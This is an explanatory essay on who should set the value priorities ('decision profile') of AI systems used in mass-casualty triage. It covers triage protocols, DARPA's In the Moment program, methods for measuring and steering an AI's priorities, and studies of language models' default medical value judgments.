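# Who should set the decision profile of an AI acting in mass-casualty triage

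## Triage under scarcity and what a decision profile is

Mass-casualty triage means sorting injured people by priority for treatment or evacuation when needs exceed the care available. Rescuers do it after bombings, train crashes and earthquakes, and medics do it in battle. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) traces the practice largely to armies, which had to treat many wounded at once. Civilian ambulance services later adopted many of their methods.

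Researchers are now building AI systems that could do part of this sorting. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a program called In the Moment in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The program set out to build AI whose triage decisions match those of trusted human experts. In October 2025, British military medics took part in trials that used the program's methods, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK defense ministry's research laboratory.

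An AI that sorts casualties needs priorities as well as medical skill, because several choices can be medically defensible at once and experienced medics disagree about them. These priorities determine how much the number of lives saved counts, and whether it matters that one of the wounded caused the incident or that another serves in the medic's own unit. Together they make up the AI's decision profile. The setting authority is the person or body with the right to fix that profile, and several parties have conflicting claims to that role.

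### How rescuers sort casualties

*Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025) defines a mass casualty incident as an emergency with more injured people than the available ambulance and hospital resources can manage. A paramedic ordinarily tries to get the best possible outcome for each patient, but in a mass casualty incident, as Lerner and colleagues put it, the emphasis moves to the best possible outcome for the greatest number.

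Most triage systems use four or five categories, each with a color that the rescuer puts on a tag:

- Immediate (red): the casualty needs life-saving care now and can benefit from it.
- Delayed (yellow): the injuries are serious and may threaten life, but the casualty will probably not get much worse over several hours.
- Minimal (green): the injuries are minor. Rescuers often call these people the "walking wounded".
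- Expectant (gray in some systems, blue in others): the casualty is alive but unlikely to survive with the resources available.

A black tag marks the dead.

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is among the best known of these systems. CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US government reference page, lists the signs a rescuer checks: ability to walk, breathing, breathing rate, circulation and ability to obey commands. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag. A casualty who is still not breathing after the rescuer opens the airway once gets a black tag. Anyone who breathes more than 30 times a minute, has poor circulation or cannot follow a simple command gets a red tag, and everyone else gets a yellow one. The assessment takes about half a minute. START has no expectant category, so a casualty who is breathing but certain to die gets a red tag, as do those whom surgery could save.

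Lerner and colleagues designed SALT (sort, assess, life-saving interventions, treatment and/or transport) as a proposed national standard for the United States, after a committee compared nine existing systems and found none well enough validated to adopt. The rescuer begins by calling out to everyone at once to decide the order of assessment. People who lie still or are visibly bleeding heavily come first, those who can wave come second, and those who can walk to a designated spot come last. During the individual assessment, the rescuer gives quick life-saving treatment, such as stopping a major hemorrhage or opening an airway, before choosing any tag. The rescuer then follows the fixed series of questions in the *SALT Triage* flowchart, starting with whether the casualty is breathing. If so, the rescuer checks whether the casualty obeys commands or moves with purpose, has a pulse in the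 limbs, breathes without distress, and has any major bleeding under control. A casualty who meets all four criteria gets a yellow or green tag. One who fails any of them gets a red tag if likely to survive given current resources, and a gray tag if not.

The evidence behind all of these systems is thin. Suda and colleagues reviewed studies up to August 2021 and concluded that no single algorithm can be shown to be superior in all respects. It is also hard to define correct triage. Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, analyzed 1,090 simulated casualties from large exercises and found that responders had triaged 83.6% of them correctly, meaning that the tag matched the one START prescribes. They suspect that many of the mismatches arose because clinicians considered signs that START omits,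 such as heart rate. The figure therefore measures compliance with START, and a medic who correctly departed from it would score lower.

### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Care and Scarce Resource Decision-Making*, a guidebook chapter from the US health department's emergency-preparedness service, distinguishes three levels of hospital care according to how scarce resources are. In conventional care, the hospital stretches its usual beds, staff and supplies, and patients get the usual quality of care. In contingency care, staff improvise, for instance by keeping critically ill patients in an anesthesia recovery area, but still aim for results equivalent to normal care. Crisis care begins when equivalent results are no longer possible. Quality then falls in proportion to the shortage, some patients face a much higher risk of death or lasting harm, and clinicians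 have to weigh each patient's needs against everyone else's. Officially recognized rules for crisis care are called crisis standards of care.

ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care Considerations* (2024) states that there is often no clear line between the second level and the third, and reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic bedside staff often saw a danger to patients that hospital leaders did not. This matters because an AI's priorities make the most difference once care reaches the crisis level. With enough helicopters, a medic who favors comrades will evacuate the same people as one who favors nobody.

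### The medical question and the value question

Suppose three people lie wounded after an attack and the evacuation helicopter has one free seat. One is a soldier from the medic's own unit, another is the attacker, and the third is a civilian bystander. The medic has given all three a red tag. The figures below are their hypothetical chances of survival.

| Casualty | With evacuation | Without evacuation | Gain |
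|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier of the medic's unit | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Wounded attacker | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Civilian bystander | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The table shows who will die without treatment and how much treatment would help. These are medical questions, and a better doctor or AI would answer them more accurately. How much weight to give each patient's benefit is a question of values, which more accurate medical predictions cannot settle.

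Three simple profiles can give the seat to three different people. A profile that prioritizes the greatest survival gain gives it to the attacker, whose chance of survival rises by 0.50. A profile that puts one's own unit first gives it to the soldier. A profile that puts blameless people first excludes the attacker but leaves the soldier and the bystander tied, since neither is to blame for the attack. This profile needs a second rule to break the tie, and if that rule is survival gain, the bystander gets the seat.

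The expected number of survivors is the sum of the three people's chances of survival. Sending the attacker gives 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.15 = 1.35, sending the bystander gives 1.30, and sending the soldier gives 1.15. Over a hundred incidents like this one, blameless first would save about five fewer people than greatest survival gain, and own unit first would save about twenty fewer.

A purely medical rule does not avoid the value question, because several rules sound medical and they disagree. "Treat whoever is worst off" selects the bystander, who has the lowest chance of survival without evacuation. "Treat whoever has the best prognosis" selects the soldier, who has the highest chance with it. Only "treat whoever benefits most" selects the attacker. Counting survival rather than years of life or quality of life is also a judgment about what matters. In an experiment on the public's preferences,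 *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* found that short-term survival chance and age had the strongest effects on whom people chose to save. The table above omits age, and including it could change the result.

Philosophers also dispute how much a small difference in the numbers should matter, and the medical facts alone don't settle the question. *The role of social justice in triage revisited* (Holzer, Biller-Andorno and Baumann, 2024) discusses an argument by the bioethicist Reid. She accepts that a patient with a 90% chance of survival should come before one with a 10% chance, but doubts that a small gap justifies treating two people in categorically different ways. On that view, the medic might regard the attacker's 0.50 and the bystander's 0.45 as equal, and use a lottery or some other consideration to decide. Reid is writing about chances of survival, but her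 point also applies to gains, and it matters in practice because no medic in the field can estimate a gain to within five percentage points. By contrast, Vogelstein and Krishnamurthi, whom Holzer and colleagues also discuss, see no good reason to accept 1,001 deaths instead of 1,000, even to correct a social injustice. Holzer and colleagues argue for a threshold, where extra deaths can be acceptable if the injustice that a policy would redress is large enough.

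### What a protocol settles and what it leaves open

A triage protocol answers value questions as well as medical ones. One such answer is the aim of doing the most good for the most people. Another is the expectant category. Under START, a breathing casualty with hopeless injuries is tagged red and competes for the first ambulance. Under SALT, the same person can be tagged gray and wait, so that the ambulance goes to somebody whom treatment is likely to save. Lerner and colleagues included the category for that reason. Both checklists also use only physical signs and leave out nationality, rank and guilt, so a rescuer who follows either one will give the attacker and the soldier the same tag if they show the same signs.

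However, SALT doesn't determine which of the three casualties in the example gets the helicopter seat, because all three are red. Lerner and colleagues point out that most systems make no distinction between patients within a category, although some of them will clearly need treatment sooner than others. They write that the decision about whom to treat or transport first needs further discussion before SALT can include any recommendation. The Sacco Triage Method, one of the nine that the committee examined, gives each patient a numerical score and sets the order of transport by score, taking available resources into account. Its designers therefore made a choice that START and SALT leave to the person on the scene.

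Some gaps are in the categories. The SALT flowchart gives no number for "likely to survive". Lerner and colleagues intend the expectant category to widen or narrow with the size of the incident, the available supplies and even the rescuer's training and comfort in using it. With thirty victims, the threshold for expectant should differ depending on whether there are four ambulances or sixteen. In the example, the attacker and the bystander are each likely to survive if they get the seat and unlikely to survive if it goes to someone else. Whether a casualty is expectant can therefore depend on who gets the seat, which is the choice the category was supposed to guide.

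Experience seems to make responders more aware of supplies as a factor in triage. Klein, Burkle and colleagues (2016), in *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders*, asked 403 emergency workers to rank six triage factors. Among the 47 who had placed a living patient in the expectant category, 62% put supplies in their top four. The share was 39% among those who had done disaster triage without using that category, and 25% among those with no disaster experience. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and a website, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Gut feeling ranked fourth overall, and 8% said they relied on it in place of any structured system. Those workers were filling gaps in the protocol with their own priorities, and an AI in the same position will also fill them with priorities of some kind.

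### The decision profile

Researchers describe a decision profile by its attributes, which are measurable dimensions of how someone decides. Two attributes matter most for the helicopter seat, merit focus and affiliation focus. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues define merit focus as how much a person prioritizes patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, and affiliation focus as how much a person prioritizes patients by their association with the person's own military unit. A target is the value, or spread of values, that an AI is told to match on each attribute.

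A small formula shows how attributes and values fit together. Give each casualty a score equal to the survival gain, add an amount *a* if the casualty belongs to the medic's unit, and subtract an amount *m* if the casualty is to blame for the attack. The seat goes to the highest score:

- soldier: 0.30 + *a*
- attacker: 0.50 − *m*
- bystander: 0.45

If *a* and *m* are both zero, the attacker is sent. Once *m* passes 0.05, the bystander ranks above the attacker, so even a slight concern with blame changes the outcome. If blame counts for nothing, the soldier is sent only when *a* exceeds 0.20, which means valuing unit membership at more than twenty percentage points of somebody's chance to live. Dstl asked its medics about a milder form of this preference, whether they would favor someone from a similar military background when all injuries were comparable. A person could say yes to that and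 still send the attacker here, since a tie-breaker needs only a tiny *a*.

A decision profile is distinct from medical competence. If the attacker's gain is 0.50, an AI that estimates it at 0.30 has made a medical error, while an AI that estimates it correctly but sends somebody else has different priorities. The usual tests of medical AI detect only medical errors, because each question has one right answer. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built a different kind of test from 62 triage scenarios, each with several plausible choices that express a high or low level of some attribute. McVay and colleagues call the same idea "AI beyond competence".

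Changing only the target can change which patient a model treats first, even when the medical facts and the software stay the same. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, gave a language model a case in which a car has injured both a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. With no target, the model chose to treat the thief first because his wounds were more severe. With a target of high "moral desert", which is closely related to merit focus, it chose the other person and cited that person's greater "moral merit". This is one case with one small model, so it is little evidence about reliability.

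A protocol is a public set of rules for everyone who uses it, while a decision profile governs what one decision-maker does when the rules give no answer, and sometimes whether that decision-maker follows them at all. Hu and colleagues include "protocol focus" among their attributes, meaning the tendency to stick to a rule even when doing so seems to waste time or effort. Two medics with the same handbook can differ on it. Attributes can also conflict. They define fairness as valuing no person more because of group membership, identity or prior actions, so anyone who scores high on fairness will find it hard to score high on merit focus or affiliation focus as well.

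Finally, a profile is more than a single decision. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) uses a distinction between first-order decisions, which concern the choice itself, and second-order decisions, which concern how to make the choice. Giving the bystander the seat is a first-order decision, while adopting a profile is a second-order decision that shapes every later case the AI handles, including cases nobody foresaw. A profile is also hard to infer from one choice. A medic who sends the bystander may care about blame, be helping whoever is worst off, or have drawn lots. Researchers therefore infer attributes from many choices across many scenarios.

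### Three powers and four candidates

"Setting the profile" covers three powers that different people could hold.

The first is the power to choose which attributes may count. Suppose a rule forbids any preference for the medic's own unit, so *a* is always zero. The soldier can then never get the seat, whatever value anyone gives *m*, because the bystander gains more and is equally free of blame. Whoever wrote the rule has removed one of the three outcomes without knowing anything about the case.

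Another power is setting the values of the attributes that remain. If blame is allowed to count, somebody still has to decide whether *m* is 0.02 or 0.10. The attacker gets priority at the lower value and the bystander at the higher one. The public could agree on whether blame should count in triage and still leave a technician to choose this number, which decides the case.

The third power is to override a decision. A medic who sees that the AI has chosen the attacker may put the bystander on the helicopter instead. This changes one outcome but not the profile. If the medic does the same every time the AI favors an attacker, however, the effect is the same as raising *m*. Overriding also takes time and attention, because somebody has to review the choice before the helicopter leaves. Delegation, in the strict sense of letting the AI's decisions be carried out without review of each case,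 removes most of the opportunity to override. A medic with forty casualties may want to delegate because there is too little time to decide each case, but that also leaves no time to check the AI's choices.

ASPR TRACIE tells hospital planners to settle a similar question in advance: "Who is authorized to make what decisions and how?" There are four main candidates to set the decision profile of an AI in mass-casualty triage. Individual clinicians have a claim because the AI acts in their place and they are responsible for the patients. The institution, such as a hospital or ambulance service, can write one set of priorities into a protocol before the emergency, so that a casualty's chances do not depend on who is on duty. Military command directs the operation in which the casualties occur and controls the helicopters, the beds and the medics' orders. Patients and the public have a claim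 because the profile ranks their lives.

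## How a profile is measured and built into an AI

Whoever sets a profile needs a way to express it in a form software can use and to check that the AI follows it. DARPA's In the Moment program has developed methods for both, but which patient an AI selects also depends on technical choices that the person setting the profile may know nothing about.

### The In the Moment program

DARPA opened the program with a call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), which sought AI that can make triage decisions with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody reviews each decision. Such an AI is hard to test because, in what DARPA calls difficult domains, no answer is uniquely right, so nobody can write an answer key. DARPA proposed instead to measure how closely an AI's priorities match those of people whom others already trust with these decisions. It expected medics to trust an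 AI more if the AI shared their priorities, a hypothesis the program has since tested. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust narrowly as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm.

DARPA also wanted priorities that users could change, because military rules of engagement and a commander's intent can change within a single operation. Developers of self-driving cars, by contrast, can decide in advance how much risk a car will take, because the rules of the road are fairly stable.

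DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the teams and their tasks:

- Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology measure the attributes of human decision-makers.
- Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the AI systems.
- CACI International runs the evaluations.
- A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses work on policy, law and ethics.

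The original plan had two phases. In the first, lasting 24 months, the teams would align AI with a group of trusted experts in triage for small military units. In the second, lasting 18 months, they would move to mass-casualty triage and align AI with one particular person. The second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, and extended the work to cyber defense, where the conflicting priorities are keeping data confidential, intact and available. Triage research continued, including the British trials of October 2025.

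The call for proposals gives two examples of eventual use, in which different people set the AI's profile. In one, soldiers with little medical training rely on an AI modeled on a group of carefully chosen experts, whose priorities become the standard for the entire force. In the other, the AI in a combat hospital copies the senior surgeon in charge, because the military would probably hold that person responsible for the AI's decisions. DARPA uses both examples to illustrate what the technology must be able to do, and doesn't argue that either arrangement is right.

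### Which attributes count

The program's attributes have changed from study to study. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes several rounds of work led by Soar Technology, each with its own list of attributes. Kitware's engineers used another list in a conference poster, *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025).

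| Work | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert, utilitarianism |
| Cohn and colleagues, first study | Willingness to deny care, quality of life, mission success |
| Cohn and colleagues, test of metrics | Maximization, orthodoxy, sacred values |
| Cohn and colleagues, later studies | Value of life, quality of life |
| Adams and colleagues | Moral judgment, ingroup bias, quality of life, value of life |
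| McVay and colleagues | Merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, search or stay |
| Dstl, British trials | Merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life, quantity of life |

"Value of life" is the priority a person gives to the number of lives saved, and "quality of life" is the priority they give to patients who will function well afterwards. "Continuing care" is the tendency to stay with a current patient instead of switching to a new one. "Search or stay" is nearly the opposite, the tendency to leave current patients and look for more.

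Some of the changes are only in name. Adams and colleagues define moral judgment in almost the same words that McVay and colleagues use for merit focus, and ingroup bias corresponds to affiliation focus. The wording still matters when someone has to approve a profile, because an officer who would reject an "ingroup bias" of 70 might authorize an "affiliation focus" of 70.

Changing the list of attributes also changes what a profile can express. The four attributes that McVay and colleagues list do not include value of life, so a person who cares most about the number of survivors cannot express that priority on the scale. So far, researchers have chosen which attributes count. Hu and colleagues drew theirs from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts, while Cohn and colleagues settled their first list with a retired military surgeon. Those are reasonable ways to find attributes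 that influence medics, but interviews about how experts decide cannot establish which attributes *should* influence triage.

### From answers to a distribution

Measurement starts with a probe, a short triage problem that forces a choice among a few options. Each option has a score on the attribute being measured. In an example from a poster by Adams and colleagues, a medic must choose between a soldier of the same unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe thigh wound. Treating the soldier scores 100 for ingroup bias, and treating the enemy scores 10. Other researchers use a scale from 0 to 1 for the same kind of score.

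Because a single choice reveals little about a profile, the researchers collect answers to many probes and turn the scores into a probability distribution, which records how often the person decides in each way. Their method is kernel density estimation. It places a small bump on the scale at each observed score and averages the bumps into one smooth curve:

f(x) = (1/nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *xᵢ* is the score of answer *i*, *K* is the shape of the bump (often a bell curve), and *h* is its width. A small *h* gives a curve with a peak at every answer, while a large *h* merges the peaks of distinct habits.

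Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. That was impractical, so they used fewer and relied on smoothing. In a trial with 32 medical professionals, about twelve probes per attribute proved too few for a detailed curve. Smoothing cannot supply the missing information. With so few answers, the shape of the curve depends heavily on *h*, so a medic's measured profile partly reflects the analyst's choice of that value.

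The next step is to compare the person's distribution, *P*, with the AI's distribution on the same probes, *Q*. The program's measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which uses the average of the two distributions, *M*:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so lower divergence means higher alignment.

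A simplified case with three possible scores (0, 0.5 and 1) shows how comparing distributions differs from comparing averages. Suppose a medic scores 0 on half the probes and 1 on the other half, perhaps because blame matters to her only when the harm was deliberate. An AI that always scores 0.5 has the same average, so it would be a perfect match judged by averages, but it never makes the same kind of choice as she does and the divergence is 1. Another AI scores 0 half the time and 0.5 half the time. Its average is 0.25, further from hers, but half of its distribution overlaps with hers and the divergence is 0.5.

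### Why single numbers failed, and what calibration added

Cohn and colleagues compared single-number targets with distributions in a small internal test. With single-number targets, alignment scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions the team had designed to be ideally aligned. Distributions spread the scores out and made differences between AI systems visible, so the team adopted them. The scores probably bunched because a probe offers only a few options. If every probe has one answer at 0.1 and another at 0.9, neither a medic whose average is 0.5 nor an AI can give an answer of 0.5.

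The poster by Adams and colleagues still scores an AI with a single number, which is one minus the gap between the AI's average attribute value and the target. Their aligned AI improved on the baseline score by an average of 31%. Because the score uses only the average value, an AI that alternated between 0 and 100 would get a perfect score for a target of 50.

When the target is a group, a distribution poses a difficulty because the experts may disagree. For the first phase, DARPA planned to align the AI with the largest cluster of experts, and it expected the evaluators' pool to contain perhaps three to five people. If three of five experts ignored blame and two gave it great weight, the AI would follow the three. The program's managers adopted this form of majority rule as a technical milestone.

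Both kinds of target also rely on the scores that somebody assigned to the options. An expert may believe that treating a particular patient shows high concern for quality of life when people choose that patient for another reason. To address this, Cohn and colleagues calibrated the probes against a reference population, a large group that answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic triage probes. They used the answers to estimate how likely a person with a given attribute value is to choose each option, then used those estimates to infer a new respondent's profile.

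A person's answers are evidence of their profile, much as symptoms are evidence of a disease. Suppose 80% of people with high merit focus treat the victim first on some probe, against 40% of people with low merit focus. Treating the victim first then doubles the odds that a new person belongs to the high group, while treating the attacker first cuts those odds to a third. Several answers together can locate a person fairly well, even if each is weak evidence.

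When Cohn and colleagues rescored an earlier experiment in this way, alignment predicted participants' trust better than it had under the original scoring. They developed the method after one attribute had given weak results, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new data. The choice of reference group also matters, because the same answers may imply one profile when calibrated against army medics and another when calibrated against civilian paramedics.

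### Steering a model with prompts and votes

The simplest way to make an AI match a target profile is to describe the target in words. Hu and colleagues wrote two prompts for each attribute, one for the high end and one for the low end. Each prompt defined the attribute and described how a person at that end behaves. The language model read this description before the triage case. A user could change the target at any time without retraining the model.

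They then added a voting procedure called weighted self-consistency. The model answers the same case ten times, five with the prompt for the target and five with the prompt for its opposite. Each answer under the target prompt counts as a vote for the chosen option, and each answer under the opposite prompt counts as a vote against it.

Suppose the target is low merit focus and the choice is between the attacker and the bystander. Under the low prompt, the model picks the attacker twice and the bystander three times. Under the high prompt, it picks the bystander all five times. A simple majority of the low-prompt answers would select the bystander. Subtracting the high-prompt votes gives the attacker 2 − 0 = 2 and the bystander 3 − 5 = −2, so the attacker gets the seat. The model tended to choose the bystander under both prompts, and the negative votes cancel much of that tendency.

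Hu and colleagues tested the method on their 62 scenarios and six attributes, using models released in 2023. A model with no target gives the same answers whether it is tested against high or low values, so its two accuracy scores add up to 100%, and 50% on each is the natural baseline. The best performer, Llama 2 13B, matched low targets 50.6% of the time without alignment, 76.1% with prompts, and 86.4% with prompts and voting. For high targets, the figures were 49.4%, 79.6% and 83.0%. The method did not work on every model. Falcon 7B's accuracy on high targets fell from 60.6% to 46.5% after alignment.

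These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the test behind them was weak. Protocol focus had only three scenarios, and whoever wrote a scenario also labeled it, with at least one colleague checking the labels. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported frequent alignment errors in the dataset, revised it and expanded it to 200 human-verified examples. On the new version, GPT-4o answering directly matched high targets 88% of the time but low targets only 22%. Voting over repeated answers raised the low-target figure to 49.5%. The researchers' own method, in which the model lists the relevant factors, weights them and totals them for each option, raised it to 68%. A much more capable model therefore still strongly favored one end of the scale, and this bias matters most when nobody sets a target.

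Prompting was also unreliable with newer models on the original scenarios. Ravichandran and colleagues found that prompts raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%, depending on the model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Kaleido, a specialized model that judges whether an action supports or opposes a stated value, reached 83%.

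### Reasoning from past cases

The Parallax team instead used case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by comparing it with old ones. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, Rauch, Addison and colleagues describe a system that stores past decisions along with an analysis of each. Part of the analysis comes from simulating many possible futures after a decision and recording how likely and how good they are.

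*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system handles a new case. The system lists the possible decisions and, for each one, retrieves the most similar decisions in its memory. It estimates the attribute values of each possible decision by averaging those of the retrieved decisions, giving closer matches more weight. It selects the decision whose estimate is nearest to the target. An investigator can trace the choice back to particular past cases, which is harder with an answer that a language model generates from a prompt.

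Mainali and colleagues compared this case-based system with Hu's voting method, using GPT-4 and GPT-5, on a thousand questions about choosing health insurance. The targets were three imaginary customers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. The two methods matched the targets about equally well, though the case-based system did slightly better on the moderate customer. Choosing insurance is very different from triage, and the case-based system had 5,000 labeled training questions. The program's published work includes no comparable set of mass-casualty decisions with known attribute values.

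### Scoring the options and measuring the distance

Kitware's later method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), separates judging the options from choosing between them. For each attribute, the language model reads the case, the attribute's definition and five similar examples with their scores. It then writes out its reasoning and predicts a score for every option. Finally, the method uses ordinary arithmetic to calculate the distance between each option's scores and the target, and chooses the closest option.

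Because the model never picks an option directly, its preferences have less influence on the outcome. The scores don't depend on the target, so the software can store them and apply a new target without running the model again. A commander or technician could therefore change the profile of a working system instantly.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from an online forum and on ratings of chatbot answers. Across a range of targets, it chose the right option 58% to 68% of the time, a modest improvement over the prompt method's 52% to 57%. Models with no target did about as well as random choice. Results on triage are stronger. McVay and colleagues report that aligned AI matched targets significantly better than baseline AI on all four of their attributes, on several pairs of attributes, and on four-attribute targets taken from real participants. The difference held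 for more than one language model.

With this method, a target can override the rules of engagement unless engineers add a separate constraint, because the distance calculation has no term for those rules. In the poster's soldier-and-enemy example, the rules require the medic to be neutral between American and non-American casualties. The baseline AI cites the rules and treats the enemy. With a target of 90 for ingroup bias, the aligned AI treats the soldier and gives his closer affiliation as the reason.

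### The helicopter seat as a distance

The same arithmetic can be applied to the three casualties competing for one helicopter seat. Suppose a model has scored the options as follows, with merit focus first and affiliation focus second: soldier (0.5, 0.9), attacker (0.1, 0.1) and bystander (0.8, 0.3). The distance from an option to the target is

d = √[(merit score − merit target)² + (affiliation score − affiliation target)²]

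For the soldier and a target of (0.2, 0.7), this is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36.

| Option | Distance to target (0.2, 0.7) | Distance to target (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Attacker | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Bystander | 0.72 | 0.61 |

With a merit target of 0.2, the AI sends the soldier if the affiliation target is 0.7 and the attacker if it is 0.2. The choice switches at an affiliation target of 0.55. If affiliation stays at 0.2 and the merit target rises above 0.45, the AI gives the seat to the bystander instead.

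Who gets the seat depends on the scores as well as the target. This hypothetical model gave the soldier a merit score of 0.5 and the bystander 0.8, although neither is to blame for the attack. If it had given both of them 0.8, the soldier's distance from the target of (0.2, 0.7) would be 0.63, and the attacker, at 0.61, would get the seat. An official could approve the target, and the choice of patient could still change with how a language model scored the soldier's merit.

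The calculation also omits survival gain. The attacker gains more from evacuation than the soldier does, but that has no effect on the distances unless it influences the model's scores or the profile includes an attribute such as value of life. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for algorithms that balance the facts of the situation against a preference for certain attributes, which a distance calculated from merit and affiliation alone does not do.

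When a profile has several attributes, some of them may be irrelevant to a given case. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), its algorithms now predict how relevant each attribute is before weighing the trade-offs. One simple way to use such a prediction is to multiply each squared difference by a weight. With the target (0.2, 0.7) and a weight of 1 on merit, the soldier gets the seat if the weight on affiliation is above 0.25, and the attacker gets it if the weight is below that. Whoever sets the target therefore also needs some control over the weights, because otherwise the software can reverse the choice without changing the approved target.

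## What happens when nobody sets the profile

A hospital or an army can install a triage AI without setting its decision profile. The AI still has to choose between soldiers, attackers and bystanders, and its choices will reflect priorities it acquired in training. These priorities are its default profile. The developer shapes them by selecting the training data, rewarding some answers over others, and writing standing instructions that users may never see. If nobody else sets the profile, the developer has in effect set it, even if no one at the company thought about triage.

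### The assumption of one correct answer

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024), an early test of language models, assumed that every triage dilemma has one correct answer. If that were true, an AI would need only competence, and its default priorities would not matter. The paper tested six models on what it called "real-world ethical dilemmas with clear solutions". These were 87 patient descriptions from training materials for START and its children's version, JumpSTART, and the models had to put each patient in one of four color categories. The answer in the training materials counted as the ethical one. Five of the six models consistently beat random guessing.

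The proprietary models mostly erred by giving patients too much care ("overcaring"), while the two open-source models mostly erred by giving too little ("undercaring"). Kirch and colleagues consider undercaring the more serious error and suspect that safety training explains the overcaring. When resources are short, however, giving one patient too much care leaves less for others, so the two kinds of error also reflect different priorities.

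The journal version, *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (2025), defends its fixed answers by arguing that triage requires people to follow a protocol and that variation among human responders does not change the clinical standard. It also acknowledges that the test simplifies real emergencies and has a Western bias, and says it is not recommending the models for real triage. The defense is reasonable for assigning tags, but a model could tag all three casualties in the helicopter example correctly and still evacuate any one of them.

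Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, started from the opposite view, that triage preferences have no single gold standard. He decided which patient in each of 200 pairs should see a doctor first, then compared three models' choices with his own. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.17 and 0.23, and between 0.01 and 0.11 on the pairs marked as hard. Another doctor might also have disagreed with Kohane, so these low scores do not show that the models were wrong. In a related experiment, he added one rule to the answer key, that patients with eye pain go first, and the ranking of the models changed considerably.

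### Consistent models and divided physicians

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePrism, a test made up of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different values. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. Two physicians reviewed each of the 110 candidate cases, and the reviewers rejected 60. Twenty-five US physicians then answered each remaining case once, and 12 language models answered each one ten times.

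The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same recommendation, and the median case split them about 18 to 7. A typical model, however, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its answers were no more likely to vary in cases that divided the physicians. In a check on three models, rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of answers, while reversing its ethical content changed 23%, so the default answers reflect fairly stable priorities.

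To estimate those priorities, the researchers tagged each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then fitted the equation

log[p/(1 − p)] = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here *p* is how often a decision-maker picks the first option, each Δ is the first option's tag minus the second's, and each *w* is the weight the decision-maker gives to that value. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add to 100%.

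Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of distances from the physicians' pooled profile that covers 95% of individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy a share of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians. The physicians' range is a lenient standard, because each physician answered each case only once and part of the spread between them is probably measurement noise. The exact profiles are also uncertain. When other physicians retagged the options, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, although the ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed little. The cases come from fields such as psychiatry, palliative care and transplantation, so they are indirect evidence about mass-casualty triage.

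As a group, the models were about as diverse as the physicians, but a patient encounters only the model the hospital has installed. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture". In a case that splits physicians 18 to 7, a patient who sees one of them at random has a 28% chance of getting the minority recommendation. If every hospital uses the same model, that chance falls to almost zero when the model gives the majority recommendation, and otherwise patients lose the recommendation that 72% of physicians would have made. Getting a second opinion from another copy of the model doesn't help.

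Suppose that 60 out of 100 medics would give a helicopter seat to the attacker and 40 would give it to the bystander. Across 100 similar incidents, each with a different medic, about 40 bystanders would be evacuated. If the same model decided every case and always selected the attacker, no bystanders would be.

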